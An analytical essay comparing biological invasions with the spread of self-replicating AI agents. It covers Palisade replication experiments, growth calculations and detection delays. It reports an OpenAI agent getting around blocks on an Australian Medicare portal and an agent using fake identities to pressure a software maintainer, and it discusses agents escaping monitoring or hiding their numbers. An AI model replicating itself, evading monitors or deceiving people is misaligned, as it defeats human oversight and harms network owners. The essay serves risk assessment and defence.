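*Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations* describes the backlog with a hazard function, which gives the chance that a species not yet established in the wild will establish itself in the next period. If 3,000 garden species each had a 0.1% chance per year, about three would establish themselves in the first year, even with no new imports. The chance can change over time. The paper argues that more gardening shortens the lags, and dates of plant introductions support this.

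The debt is hard to estimate because many garden plants will never spread. Kowarik counted about 3,150 alien woody species in cultivation in Germany, of which 210 had begun to spread in Berlin and Brandenburg. He suggested that it might be only a matter of time before *Paulownia tomentosa*, an ornamental tree then confined to warmer parts of the country, spread in Berlin too. According to a footnote, someone found one growing wild there in October 1995.

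The nearest AI equivalent of invasion debt, the future invasions expected from species already introduced, is the stock of open models that people have already downloaded. A company cannot recall those copies, even if it stops offering the model. A model that cannot replicate today might do so later with a better harness, even if its weights have not changed. Invasion debt may matter less for AI than in botany, however, because a newer and more capable model might escape first.

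### Delays that could affect AI agents

Slow maturation explains some of the longest plant lags but could hardly delay software. Perennials made up 63% of the species with lags of over 100 years in Robeck and colleagues' data, whereas the agent in the four-country experiment produced three successive copies in under three hours. Agents don't need pollinators either. They could still lag if they need a minimum number of copies to cooperate, or if copies can change and must adapt before they spread quickly.

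A shortage of suitable servers is a more likely cause of a lag, and even a temporary end to the shortage might let agents spread, much as one cool summer seems to have let the water flea spread. If a common software flaw went unpatched for a week, a small group of agents could use it to reach many machines. Patching the flaw would block that route but would not remove the copies already installed.

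Agents can also lie dormant. The water flea's resting eggs survive for up to three years, while a stored copy of a model's weights does not age. But something has to restart the copy, and any stolen passwords it relies on may have stopped working by then. An agent might also keep its numbers low on purpose, because someone instructed it to or because it had worked out that growth would attract attention. The plant records can't be used to estimate how long such a deliberate delay might last.

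### The Medicare portal case

A 2026 incident in Australia, which involved no replication, gives one measured delay between an agent's unauthorised action and a report to those affected. In an internal OpenAI evaluation, an agent was researching public spending on medicine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the agent met repeated blocks on a public website for Medicare statistics, got around them on 18 June, and reached non-public files. OpenAI said the material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

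OpenAI learned of the access during a review in August, at least 44 days after it happened. It notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, by writing to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. The agency that ran the site took another five days to alert Australia's cyber security centre. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

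A population that doubled every week would grow about 4,000-fold in 84 days, and one that doubled every month would grow about sevenfold. But a single case can't establish a typical delay, and a growing population would probably leave more traces than one agent on one website. On the other hand, OpenAI was running this agent itself and could review what it had done. If an agent with its own weights were running on stolen servers, no developer would have records of its actions, and discovery would depend on the servers' owners or whoever the agent harmed.

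People can infer more from a quiet period if they can detect small populations. A population that began with one agent and doubled every week would reach a thousand in about ten weeks. If people could reliably detect a thousand agents, a quiet year would be good evidence that no such population had started more than about ten weeks earlier, plus any delay in reporting. It would not rule out a population that had started a month ago and had about 16 members, a group that stayed at fifty for lack of servers, or copies stored on a disk. Nobody has measured how many rogue agents it would take for anyone to notice them. In Lake Mendota, even sampling every two weeks missed the water flea for more than a decade.

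## The speed of spread

The speed at which a population spreads depends on how quickly it grows and how far its members travel. In the simplest model that combines these two factors, the front advances at a constant speed. This model works well for some animals, but not for species whose members occasionally travel very far. It hardly applies to software, because physical distance matters little on a computer network.

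### A front with a constant speed

Suppose a population starts from a single founder on an open plain, and its members wander at random and multiply without limit. If they increase at a rate r, there are e^(rt) of them after a time t. Their average squared distance from the starting point is then 4Dt, where the diffusion coefficient, D, measures how fast random wandering scatters them. The typical distance therefore grows only with the square root of time, so it takes four times as long to wander twice as far.

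Skellam (1951), in *Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations*, worked out where the edge of such a population would be. The fraction of individuals more than a distance R from the start is

e^(−R²/4Dt)

Multiplying this by the size of the population gives the expected number beyond R:

e^(rt − R²/4Dt)

Skellam put the edge at the distance beyond which he would expect to find just one individual. The expected number is one when the exponent is zero, which happens when R² = 4rDt², or

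R = 2√(rD) × t

The edge therefore moves at a constant speed of 2√(rD). Each animal takes longer to get each additional kilometre from the start, but the number of animals keeps growing, and a few of them keep heading outwards. The geneticist Ronald Fisher had found the same speed in 1937 using an equation that includes crowding. Crowding doesn't change the speed because there are few individuals at the edge.

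For example, if a population has r = 0.5 per year, which means it grows by about 65% a year, and D = 50 km² per year, then rD is 25 km² per year². The square root of that is 5 km per year, and the front advances at twice this rate, or 10 km per year. To double that speed, either r or D would have to be four times as large.

The occupied area grows with the square of time, which is much slower than exponential growth. In the example, the area takes about four years to double from its size at year 10 and about eight years to double from its size at year 20. Animals in the middle have already filled the land around them, so only those near the edge add new territory.

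Skellam tested the idea on the muskrat, a North American rodent introduced to central Europe in 1905. He took a published map of its apparent boundaries in different years and plotted the square root of the enclosed area against time. If the front moves at a constant speed, the points should fall on a straight line, and they roughly did. But this method averages the speed over all directions. The lecture notes *Diffusion Models* give speeds for the muskrat's front that range from 0.9 to 25.4 km per year. A straight line is also weak evidence that the animals moved at random, because other kinds of movement can produce a constant speed.

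Skellam also used the formula in reverse, to investigate how oaks had spread some 600 miles to northern Britain after the last ice age. He assumed at most 300 generations and a deliberately exaggerated 9 million surviving offspring per tree. Even then, the typical distance between a parent and its offspring had to be at least half a mile, much further than acorns fall. He concluded that animals such as rooks must have carried the acorns, unless some oaks had survived the ice in sheltered valleys.

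### Rare long journeys

The formula assumes that travel distances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which very long journeys are extremely rare. Kot, Lewis and van den Driessche (1996), in *Dispersal Data and the Spread of Invading Organisms*, point out that in real measurements, more individuals usually stay close to home and more travel very far than in a bell curve with the same average spread. If the chance of a long journey falls slowly enough with distance, the distribution is "fat-tailed" and the front keeps accelerating.

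In a 1943 study, Dobzhansky and Wright released genetically marked fruit flies and recaptured them at various distances. Kot and colleagues put five curves fitted to these data into the same model of population growth. Four curves gave invasions that spread at a constant speed, and the bell curve gave the slowest. The fifth, which fitted the data best, gave an accelerating invasion. If each fly leaves ten descendants in the next generation, their formulas put the edge of the invasion about 1.2 km away after 20 generations with the bell curve and about 45 km away with the best-fitting curve.

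The recaptures behind both figures covered only a few hundred metres. A researcher could therefore measure ordinary movement quite accurately and still be badly wrong about the speed of an invasion, which depends on journeys too rare to show up in the data. In *Accelerating invasions and the asymptotics of fat-tailed dispersal*, Liu and Kot show that for some distributions with even fatter tails, an invasion can advance geometrically, with its distance from the start multiplying by a roughly constant factor each generation.

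Real populations can't accelerate like this for long. The equations let a tiny fraction of a fly land far away and multiply, but only whole flies can land, and one that lands far away may find no mate. Kot and colleagues found that an Allee effect, in which a population grows more slowly when it is sparse, can slow an invasion or stop one that starts in too small an area. They also found that it can make an invasion accelerate, so a front that speeds up doesn't prove long-distance travel. Evolution can also make a front speed up, as with the cane toads of Australia.

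### Satellite colonies and the Argentine ant

Many species combine short local movements with occasional long jumps, which ecologists call stratified dispersal. According to *The Initial Dispersal and Spread of an Intentional Invader*, the two kinds of movement usually have completely different causes. An insect might fly a few hundred metres by itself but cross a continent in a lorry.

Jumps speed up an invasion partly because they create more edge. A circular range with a radius of 100 km has an edge about 630 km long. A hundred colonies, each with a radius of 10 km, cover the same total area but have a total of about 6,300 km of edge. If every edge advances at the same speed, the hundred colonies gain ground ten times as fast, at least until they start to merge.

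The Argentine ant is a good example because it spreads so poorly by itself. In most ant species, winged queens fly off to found new colonies, but Argentine ant queens walk to a new nest with some of the workers. *Patterns of spread in biological invasions dominated by long-distance jump dispersal* (Suarez, Holway and Case, 2001) reconstructs the ant's history at three spatial scales from earlier publications, museum records and new surveys. Within about a century, people had carried it to six continents and many oceanic islands. It also spread across the United States mainly when people carried it over long distances. Even at a kilometre a year on foot, a colony would need about 4,000 years to cross the country.

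*From introduction to equilibrium* also attributes the ant's spread in north-eastern Spain mainly to long jumps. The ant may already have reached its regional limits, but it still has local gaps to fill, particularly along the coast. A map of its outer limits would therefore overstate how much land it occupies.

### Distance on a network

Physical distance is a poor guide to where a species that travels with cargo will spread. Genetic evidence suggests that two Argentine ant nests in Perth probably came from Adelaide, more than 2,000 km away, while a farm just outside an infested city might stay free of the ants for years if little freight goes there. *From detection to action*, a 2026 review, describes models that combine ordinary diffusion with a graph, a set of places joined by links such as motorways and shipping routes. In these models, two places are close if a lot of traffic moves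 between them.

Physical distance matters even less to an AI agent. Palisade Research found that a Qwen agent copying itself between machines in four countries had no more trouble crossing a border than moving within a region, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Borders would mostly hinder the people trying to shut such an agent down, since they might need several governments to cooperate.

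Networks still have barriers. Whether an agent can spread from one computer to another depends on whether the second accepts connections from the first, what passwords protect it and whether it has a flaw the agent can exploit. A company's internal network can resemble an island, hard to reach from outside but easy to move around once an agent has got in.

The lack of physical distance also removes a limit that slows the muskrat's spread. If every copy can reach every machine, none is confined to a crowded area, and each can keep making copies. Growth can then stay exponential until suitable targets become scarce.

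### The Slammer worm

A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network, often finds its targets by trying addresses at random. If a is the fraction of vulnerable machines it has already infected, the standard model is

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

K is the number of machines that one copy infects per unit of time at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. The factor (1 − a) accounts for copies finding machines that are already infected. At first, the number of infections doubles every (ln 2)/K, or about 0.69/K, units of time. Once half the vulnerable machines have the worm, each copy infects new ones at half the original rate. This S-shaped pattern is called logistic growth.

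The Slammer worm began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software. Microsoft had released a fix about six months earlier, but many machines did not have it. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 overall. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic disrupted cash machines and led to cancelled flights.

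The speed depended largely on how many machines were vulnerable and how fast each copy searched for them. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so if 75,000 machines were vulnerable, about one address in 57,000 belonged to one of them. Early on, an average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second, so it would have found a vulnerable machine about every 14 seconds. That implies a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured value. With a tenth as many vulnerable machines, infections would have taken about ten times as long to double. When a worm searches at random, scarce targets limit how fast it spreads as well as how many machines it finally infects.

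Slammer could search so fast because the whole worm, at 376 bytes, fitted into a single packet of data, and it didn't wait for a reply before trying the next address. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for replies, and its infections doubled about every 37 minutes. It still infected more than 359,000 machines in a day, probably more than Slammer did.

The logistic model fitted Slammer well at first but later overestimated its growth. At the initial rate, a worm starting on one machine would have reached 90% of 75,000 machines in under three minutes. Slammer slowed after about three minutes because its copies were competing for bandwidth and overloading parts of the network. Many network operators began blocking its traffic within an hour, which reduced the congestion but came too late to prevent infections. Moore and colleagues concluded that people cannot respond fast enough to stop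 such a worm, so defences have to be automatic.

### Palisade's simulation

Palisade Research built a public simulator to estimate how fast AI agents might multiply if they were as successful outside the laboratory as in its experiments. According to The Decoder, a simulation based on Claude Opus produced about 13,000 replicas in 12 hours. At that rate, a population starting from one copy would double about every 53 minutes. That is much slower than the Slammer worm spread but not far from the rate of Code Red.

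A simple calculation gives almost the same result. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, as Opus 4.6 did, the population multiplies by 1.81 each round. After 12 hours, or 16 rounds, it reaches about 13,300 copies.

The result is very sensitive to the success rate. The same calculation would give about 96 copies at 33%, the rate for Qwen3.6-27B, but only 16 at 19%, the rate for Qwen3.5-122B. This is a serious problem for the simulated figure, because the Opus agents in the experiment installed Qwen3.5-122B, not Opus. If one Opus agent kept installing Qwen models, and those models copied themselves at their own measured rate, there would be about 65 Qwen copies after 12 hours.

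The simulation also assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Its success rates come from Palisade's easy, preselected targets, and nobody was trying to remove the copies. Palisade's researchers describe the result as an upper limit. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks quoted by Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He expects that even medium-level monitoring in a real company would make the outcome much less alarming.

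But some real defences would work too slowly. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. At that pace, most copies would survive the 12 hours of the simulation. Monitoring would help far more by blocking the break-in or interrupting the transfer of the weights than by prompting an investigation the following week.

### What would slow a large model

The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 300 million times as large as the Slammer worm. In most of Palisade's runs, the attacking agent and its target were on the same physical server, so we probably can't learn much from the transfer times about copying over ordinary internet connections. If several copies had to share one connection, they would also slow one another down, as copies of the worm did.

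But file size may not be much of an obstacle between data centres. In the four-country experiment, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B took about 54 minutes per copy, including the time to break into each machine and start the new copy. If an agent downloaded its weights from a public repository instead, the repository could block the download.

The need for suitable hardware is probably a bigger constraint, one that Slammer barely faced because it could run on almost any machine with the vulnerable software. Suppose 10,000 machines, scattered at random among 4.3 billion internet addresses, had both the right hardware and a flaw the agent could exploit. About one address in 430,000 would then be suitable. At 4,000 attempts a second, Slammer would find one in under two minutes, while an agent that checked one address a second would need about five days.

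Instead of searching at random, an agent could use ordinary scanning software to check addresses quickly, or look first at networks likely to have the right processors. A language model might choose targets better than a simple worm, but Air and colleagues did not test this, and their measured times exclude the search.

Even a long search would not necessarily stop the population from growing. If each copy needed a day to find a target and then 45 minutes to attempt a replication, with the same 81% success rate, the population would double about every 29 hours. It would reach 13,000 in 16 to 17 days instead of 12 hours, if there were enough suitable machines. At that speed, a ten-day detection time would leave defenders a chance to remove some early copies before the population became large. If only 5,000 machines were suitable and each could run one copy, the population could never exceed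 5,000, and finding unoccupied machines would take longer as it approached that limit.

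## Missing enemies and unprepared natives

A species may do better in a new place than at home because its predators, parasites and diseases have not followed it there, which ecologists call enemy release. It may also do well because the native species have never met anything like it and defend themselves badly. Prey may fail to recognise a new predator, and plants may have no resistance to a new poison. An escaped AI agent could benefit in both ways, since it leaves its developer's monitoring behind and may deal with people who have never encountered one.

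### The enemy release hypothesis

Keane and Crawley (2002) set out the argument for plants in *Exotic plant invasions and the enemy release hypothesis*. It assumes that natural enemies limit the plant in its native range. If drought or shade keeps a plant scarce there, losing its enemies will make little difference. The argument also requires that few of those enemies reach the new range, particularly specialists that attack only one or a few species. Enemies already in the new range must harm the newcomer less than they harm its native competitors. Finally, the newcomer must turn this advantage into larger numbers, which it can't do by producing twice as many seeds if there is no open ground for them to grow in.

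The argument fails if any of these premises is false. Ecologists have much better evidence that invaders lose enemies than for the other premises.

### Diseases and parasites left behind

In 2003, Mitchell and Power compared the diseases of 473 plant species in Europe, where they are native, and in the United States, where people had introduced them. On average, a plant species had 84% fewer species of fungus and 24% fewer viruses in the United States. That year, Torchin and colleagues published a similar comparison of 26 animal species, including molluscs, fish, birds and mammals. The average animal species had 16 species of parasite in its native range, and only three of them had come with it to the new range. It had picked up new parasites there, but only about a quarter as many as it had lost.

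Torchin and Mitchell (2004) review both studies and explain how introduced species lose their parasites. A few founders may happen to be uninfected, especially if they travel as seeds or larvae. Some parasites need two or three different hosts to complete their life cycle, and one of those hosts may be absent from the new place. A disease that spreads between hosts can also die out while the new population is sparse. Repeated introductions give parasites more chances to arrive, which may be why introduced black rats have kept 38% of their native parasites, an unusually high share.

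Lists of species can miss part of the loss. A fungus that infects the flowers of bladder campion would be on the lists for both Europe and North America, but one researcher found it in 36% of the European populations examined and only 8% of the American ones.

The lists can also overstate how many enemies a species has lost. Suppose a plant has 40 enemies across Europe, but only 12 live near the port it sailed from, and six of those reach America. A comparison of continents would show a loss of 34 enemies, although the founding population lost only six. Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2004) make this criticism in *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?* and add that researchers often study parasites more thoroughly in the host's native range. Both of the 2003 studies tried to correct for such problems. Mitchell and Power accounted for the size of each plant's range,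 and Torchin and colleagues averaged the number of parasites across native populations instead of adding them up. Averaging works less well if the founders came from an unusual population.

### Why losing enemies may not help

Even an accurate count of lost enemies says little about how much better off the invader is, because some enemies do far more harm than others. Torchin and Mitchell express the benefit as

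R = Σ(Mₙ × Vₙ) − Σ(Mᵢ × Vᵢ)

M is the average abundance of a parasite species and V is its virulence, or how much harm it does. The first sum covers all the parasites in the native range, and the second covers all those in the introduced range.

Suppose an animal has ten species of parasite at home. Nine do one unit of harm each and the tenth does 41, for a total of 50. An animal that loses the nine mild species has escaped 90% of its parasite species but only 18% of the harm, while losing just the tenth would spare it 82% of the harm. Torchin and Mitchell knew of no study that had measured every term in the formula.

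Colautti and colleagues therefore distinguish enemy reduction, in which a species has fewer enemies, from enemy release, in which having fewer enemies changes the size or growth of its population. They point out that almost every alien species should lose some enemies, including the many that never become invasive, so the loss alone can't explain why a few species take over. Mitchell and Power found that, among the European plants they studied, those that had lost more of their diseases appeared on more American lists of harmful weeds. This partly answers the objection, but it is only a correlation, and states disagree on what makes a weed harmful.

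The best way to test the hypothesis is to remove the enemies in both ranges and compare how much the species benefits. DeWalt and colleagues did this with soapbush, a tropical shrub, by treating plants with fungicide and insecticide in Costa Rica, where it is native, and Hawaii, where it is invasive. The treatment helped only in the shade of Costa Rican forests. This fits the shrub's distribution, since it grows only in open places in Costa Rica but has invaded forests and open ground in Hawaii.

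Other experiments gave less clear results. European beachgrass has 90% fewer species of harmful root worms in California than in the Netherlands, but experiments with sterilised soil gave no evidence that this had helped it. Black cherry seedlings suffered from soil diseases in North America, their native range, and not in Europe. But they grew more than twice as well in European soil as in North American soil, whether or not the researchers had sterilised it, so something else about the soil probably mattered too.

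An invader also has to compete with the plants around it, and the evidence that enemies affect it less than they affect those plants is even weaker. Colautti and colleagues found 13 studies that compared alien and native species living in the same place. Enemies affected the aliens less in four studies and more in four, and the other five found no clear difference.

Later, larger reviews have found much the same pattern. The preprint *How strong is enemy release?*, by Zeng, Schembri and colleagues, compiles 691 comparisons covering plants, animals and algae. On average, introduced species faced 30% of the enemy pressure they faced at home and 57% of the pressure on related native species. But in 36% of the comparisons, the introduced population was under more pressure. The average difference was large when researchers counted kinds of enemy, smaller when they measured damage, and not statistically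 significant when they measured the host's survival, growth or reproduction.

Individual studies can still find very large differences in damage. *The great escape* (Xirocostas et al., 2023) found that 16 plant species suffered about seven times as much damage from plant-eating animals in their native ranges as in their introduced ones. Whether a difference of this size makes a plant invasive depends on how much the damage was limiting it. Brian and Catford, ecologists at King's College London, treat the effect of release on a species' performance as the product of three factors: the impact of its enemies, their diversity, and how the host has adapted to them. If one factor is close to zero, release has little effect even when the others are large.

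### Enemies that help the invader

Parker, Burkepile and Hay (2006) came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the enemy release hypothesis in *Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions*. They pooled 63 field experiments, covering more than 100 alien plant species, in which researchers had added or excluded herbivores. Native herbivores held alien plants back, but alien herbivores increased the abundance of alien plants relative to native ones by nearly 70%, according to Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked.

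Their explanation is that plants are worst at resisting animals they did not evolve with. Alien plants in North America face native herbivores that are new to them. Native plants there face the cattle, goats and rabbits that Europeans brought, which plants from Europe may have evolved with. An alien plant can therefore benefit when its old enemies arrive, if they do more damage to its competitors.

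Invaders can also harm natives by feeding enemies that both share. Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025), in *When the novelty wears off*, show this with a model of two plants that do not compete for space or food. While a plant is too sparse to crowd itself, its population grows at roughly

r − aP

Here r is a plant's growth rate without enemies, P is the number of enemies, and a is the rate at which each enemy kills the plants. Suppose r is 0.2 per year for a slow-growing native plant and 1.0 for a fast-growing invader. If the invader supports enough enemies to make aP equal to 0.4 for both plants, the native declines at 0.2 per year while the invader still grows at 0.6. Both lose the same share of plants to enemies, but the invader wins because it grows fast enough to replace its losses.

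*Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities* reports an experiment in which alien plants supported more kinds of herbivore than natives did and suffered more damage. The aliens' total weight was 30% lower where the researchers added herbivores than where they kept them out. The aliens still dominated, apparently because they grew so fast.

Dickie and colleagues conclude that there is now more evidence against enemy release than for it, although it seems to explain some invasions. They expect spillover to matter mainly for fast-growing plants that have become abundant, because a scarce plant can't support many extra enemies. Escaping enemies may also help an invader only temporarily, since invaders tend to gain new ones over decades.

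### Biological control as a test

If an invader thrives because its enemies are missing, introducing one of them should reduce its numbers. Classical biological control tries this with an enemy from the pest's native range. For example, people imported a leaf-eating beetle from Europe to control St John's wort in North America.

Colautti and colleagues report that about 40 to 80% of the species introduced for biological control fail to control their targets, even after careful screening. The share of pests controlled could be higher than the 20 to 60% of introduced species that succeed, because people often try several enemies against the same pest. If each of three enemies had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 66% of the time.

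Success with an imported enemy shows that the enemy can limit the invader, but not that the enemy's absence caused the invasion. The imported enemy is itself an alien species and may have left its own parasites behind, so it could be more effective in the new range than it was at home. Failure doesn't show that enemies are unimportant either, since the imported species might not have survived the climate or might have been the wrong enemy to choose.

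An enemy introduced to control an invader may also become food for something else. People introduced two species of gall fly to North America to control spotted knapweed, a European plant. Deer mice ate so many of the larvae that these made up as much as 86% of their diet, and too few flies survived to control the weed. The larvae live in the flower heads, so the mice also swallowed seeds and spread them nearby. Researchers later found living knapweed seeds in the droppings of owls that had apparently eaten the mice, so the flies may have helped the plant spread.

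### Prey naivety

Prey are naive when they fail to recognise a predator they did not evolve with, or fail to respond well to it. Banks and Dickman (2007) distinguish three levels of naivety. At the first, an animal does not recognise the predator as dangerous and may let it approach. At the second, it recognises the danger but responds in the wrong way, such as by freezing when the predator hunts by smell. At the third, it responds correctly, but the predator is too fast or skilful. Teaching animals to recognise the predator could help at the first level but would do little at the third.

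Salo and colleagues (2007), in *Alien predators are more dangerous than native predators to prey populations*, pooled field experiments that changed the numbers of predatory mammals or birds. Alien predators had about twice as much effect on their prey as native predators did. Much of the difference came from the Australian mainland, where foxes and cats had an exceptionally large effect, so the average may not apply elsewhere. The experiments measured the effect on prey numbers but not its cause. An alien predator could do more damage because its prey are naive, or because it has left its own enemies behind and become unusually common.

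The brown tree snake probably benefited from both naive prey and a steady supply of other food on the Pacific island of Guam. Native birds there had evolved without a predator like it. A predator that eats most of its prey usually becomes scarcer itself, which gives the survivors a chance to recover. But the snake could also eat lizards from its native range that had reached Guam too. These lizards had evolved alongside the snake and coped with it better, and they kept its numbers high while it ate the last of the vulnerable animals. Ecologists call this hyperpredation, and on Guam it contributed to the loss of more than a dozen native species of birds, reptiles and bats.

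Cox and Lima (2006) argue that prey naivety is much more common in lakes and rivers than on continents or in the sea. Land separates lakes, so the fish in a lake may have evolved with only a few kinds of predator. On most continents, animals have mixed repeatedly over millions of years, so prey have usually met something that hunts roughly like a cat or dog. Australia and remote islands are the main exceptions on land, because they were isolated for so long. If Cox and Lima are right, having met a predator that hunts in a similar way matters more than having met the particular species.

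An invader can also be naive. *Prey naïveté rather than enemy release*, a study of an invasive spider facing a native predator, points out that a species leaving its old enemies behind immediately meets new ones it has no history with.

### Novel weapons

According to the novel weapons hypothesis, an invader can also have an advantage because it has a trait that is new to the native species and harms them. The usual examples are chemicals that plants release into the soil, but Jeschke and colleagues also count the poison of the cane toad, a species that people took from the Americas to Australia.

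Callaway and Aschehoug (2000) tested the idea with diffuse knapweed, a Eurasian relative of spotted knapweed that has invaded North America. They grew it with grasses from its native range and with closely related North American grasses, and it reduced the growth of the American grasses more. When they added activated carbon, which binds many chemicals, to the soil, the American grasses did better against the knapweed, but the Eurasian ones did not. This suggested that the Eurasian grasses had adapted to something in the soil that was new to the American grasses.

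Critics have pointed out that activated carbon can change soil nutrients and affect plant growth even when there is no poison to absorb. Researchers had also identified catechin as the chemical spotted knapweed uses to poison its neighbours, but later measurements found much less of it in the soil than first reported. Spotted knapweed may also have benefited from escaping soil microbes that slow its growth in Europe. Both explanations could be true, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes to the plant's success. In one study, the effect of sterilising the soil ranged from a 24% decrease in the plant's growth to a 900% increase, depending on where the soil came from.

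Diseases that invaders bring with them can have a similar effect, which helps the invaders. American crayfish brought a fungus-like parasite to Europe, and it wiped out most native crayfish populations. In Britain, introduced grey squirrels seem to be replacing red squirrels partly because they carry a virus that red squirrels are more vulnerable to.

### Teaching quolls to avoid toads

Some native animals can learn about a new danger quickly if their first encounter doesn't kill them. The northern quoll, a small carnivorous marsupial, often dies when it attacks a large cane toad. O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010) fed captive quolls small dead toads containing a chemical that made the quolls feel sick. They then released these quolls and some untrained ones where toads lived. The trained quolls survived longer, and some of the untrained ones died soon after attacking a toad.

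This method, called conditioned taste aversion, works because many animals learn to avoid a food after it has made them ill once. A quoll can learn this relatively safely by eating a small toad, but one that starts with a large toad may die. The method protects only trained animals, unless they pass the habit on, and it does nothing about other predators or habitat loss.

### Monitors and defenders of AI agents

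A developer testing an agent can record what it does and shut it down. If the agent copies its weights to a stolen server, it leaves that monitoring behind, much as an invading plant leaves behind its specialist diseases. If the agent instead relies on a company's hosted model, that company remains a potential enemy.

How much an agent gains from escaping depends on whether its home monitoring was restraining it. In the attack on Hugging Face, Hugging Face's defenders acted six days before the agent's home monitors did. In the Medicare case, OpenAI discovered the access before the Australian government did, so that agent would probably have gained more by escaping.

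An escaped agent also enters networks that already have defenders. Firewalls, malware scanners and system administrators respond to signs such as a stolen password or an unusual transfer, whether a person or an AI is responsible. Hosting companies suspend customers who don't pay. These defences resemble generalist enemies because they can work against AI agents without having been designed for them. Parker and colleagues' findings suggest that generalists can be especially effective against newcomers that haven't encountered them before. An agent that has practised only on simplified test networks might be easy to catch with decoy files or fake passwords.

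Colautti and colleagues suggest that newcomers may also be vulnerable because a population that starts from a few founders has little genetic variety, so a disease that affects one member may affect most of them. Copies of a single model may likewise share a weakness, and a defence that stops one copy would probably stop many. Unlike a plant, however, an agent can know about its new enemies in advance, because language models learn from large amounts of text, including security manuals and reports of past attacks.

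Enemies that agents attract could also harm others. If agents' attacks led websites to block automated visitors, harmless programs such as archiving tools might suffer more than agents that could pass for people.

Researchers could test how much these factors matter with an experiment like the soapbush one. They could run the same agent in a sealed network with and without ordinary defences, and separately with and without the developer's monitoring, and count the working copies that survive. The Palisade experiments can't show whether generalist defences would make up for the loss of that monitoring, because their targets had no such defences. Defenders may also use AI agents, which would make today's defences a poor guide to future ones.

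### Human naivety

By Cox and Lima's reasoning, people's long experience with fraudsters should help them resist an agent that lies to get a password, because the agent uses similar methods. However, some of the signs that people rely on may no longer work. For example, support from several independent strangers is usually good evidence that a request is reasonable, but one agent can easily pose as all of them.

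An agent tried something like this in runs that the UK AI Security Institute carried out in July 2026. It used fake identities to press the maintainer of a shared program, who decides which changes go into it, to accept code. The maintainer refused, but this is only one case, and a less careful maintainer might have given in. A maintainer who checks every change the same way does not have to work out whether the contributor is an AI.

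Each of the three levels of naivety calls for a different defence. Someone who does not realise that an account belongs to an agent might benefit from a label or a warning. Someone who suspects it but asks for proof that an agent can easily fake, such as a friendly personal message, needs a better test. Someone at the third level knows they are dealing with an agent but still loses to it.

Some evidence suggests that AI could be effective at that level. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuading someone to give to charity differs from persuading an administrator to hand over access, and a person may have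 good reasons to change their mind. But the results suggest that long experience of human persuaders may not be enough protection. Rules that still apply when someone has been persuaded, such as requiring a second person to approve any new access, might work better.

People could also learn from a harmless version of the danger, as the quolls did. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails and show a warning to anyone who clicks, and they could do the same with simulated AI agents. But an agent, unlike a cane toad, can change what people have learned to recognise, such as its writing style or its story. Training would have to teach habits that work against any impostor, such as calling a colleague back on a known number, and people would probably need to practise them regularly.

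## What makes a place easy to invade

Ecologists use "invasibility" for how easily newcomers can establish themselves in a given place, as distinct from how good any particular species is at invading. A long list of alien species doesn't prove that a place is easy to invade, because it may simply have received more arrivals. Lonsdale (1999), in *Global patterns of plant invasions and the concept of invasibility*, separated the two with a simple equation:

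E = I × S

E is the number of alien species established in a region, and I is the number that people have introduced there. S, the share of introduced species that survive, measures the region's invasibility. Suppose people have introduced 2,000 species to a busy port, where 200 have become established, and 50 to a remote valley, where 20 have. The port has ten times as many established alien species, but the valley is four times as invasible. Researchers often know E but not I, so they cannot calculate S. The tens rule is hard to test for the same reason.

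### Diversity and the invasion paradox

In *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958), the British ecologist Charles Elton argued that communities with many species resist newcomers better than those with few. He pointed to farmland, where pests break out more often than in natural forest, and to oceanic islands, which have few native species and seemed especially easy to invade. The usual explanation is competition, since many species living together probably use most of the light, water and food and leave little for a newcomer.

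Experiments in small plots mostly support Elton's claim that places with more native species are harder to invade. Researchers sow some plots with few native species and others with many, expose them all to the same invaders, and usually find fewer invaders in the plots with more species. Part of this effect may be chance, because a plot with more species is more likely to include one that can keep the invader out by itself. If one in ten native species can do this, a plot with one randomly chosen species has a 10% chance of including one, and a plot with eight has about a 57% chance.

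Surveys of whole regions tend to find the opposite, with more alien plants where there are more native ones. Fridley, Stachowicz and colleagues (2007) reviewed this conflict in *The invasion paradox*. They identified eight processes that could each produce one of the two patterns, a negative or a positive relationship between native and alien species numbers, but none that could produce both. They doubted that any simple general theory would explain both patterns.

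The two findings can both be true. For example, three plots on a stony hillside might have 2, 4 and 6 native species and 3, 2 and 1 alien species, while three plots in a fertile valley have 12, 14 and 16 native species and 9, 8 and 7 alien species. Within each site, the plots with more native species have fewer alien ones, but across all six plots the two increase together because good soil suits both.

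*Species diversity and biological invasions* (Levine, 2000) found a similar pattern along a Californian river. Alien plants were most common in the patches of vegetation with the most species. But when Levine varied the number of species himself, the richer patches resisted invaders better. The river seems to have delivered more seeds to the naturally diverse patches (a high I, in Lonsdale's terms), and this outweighed their greater resistance (a low S).

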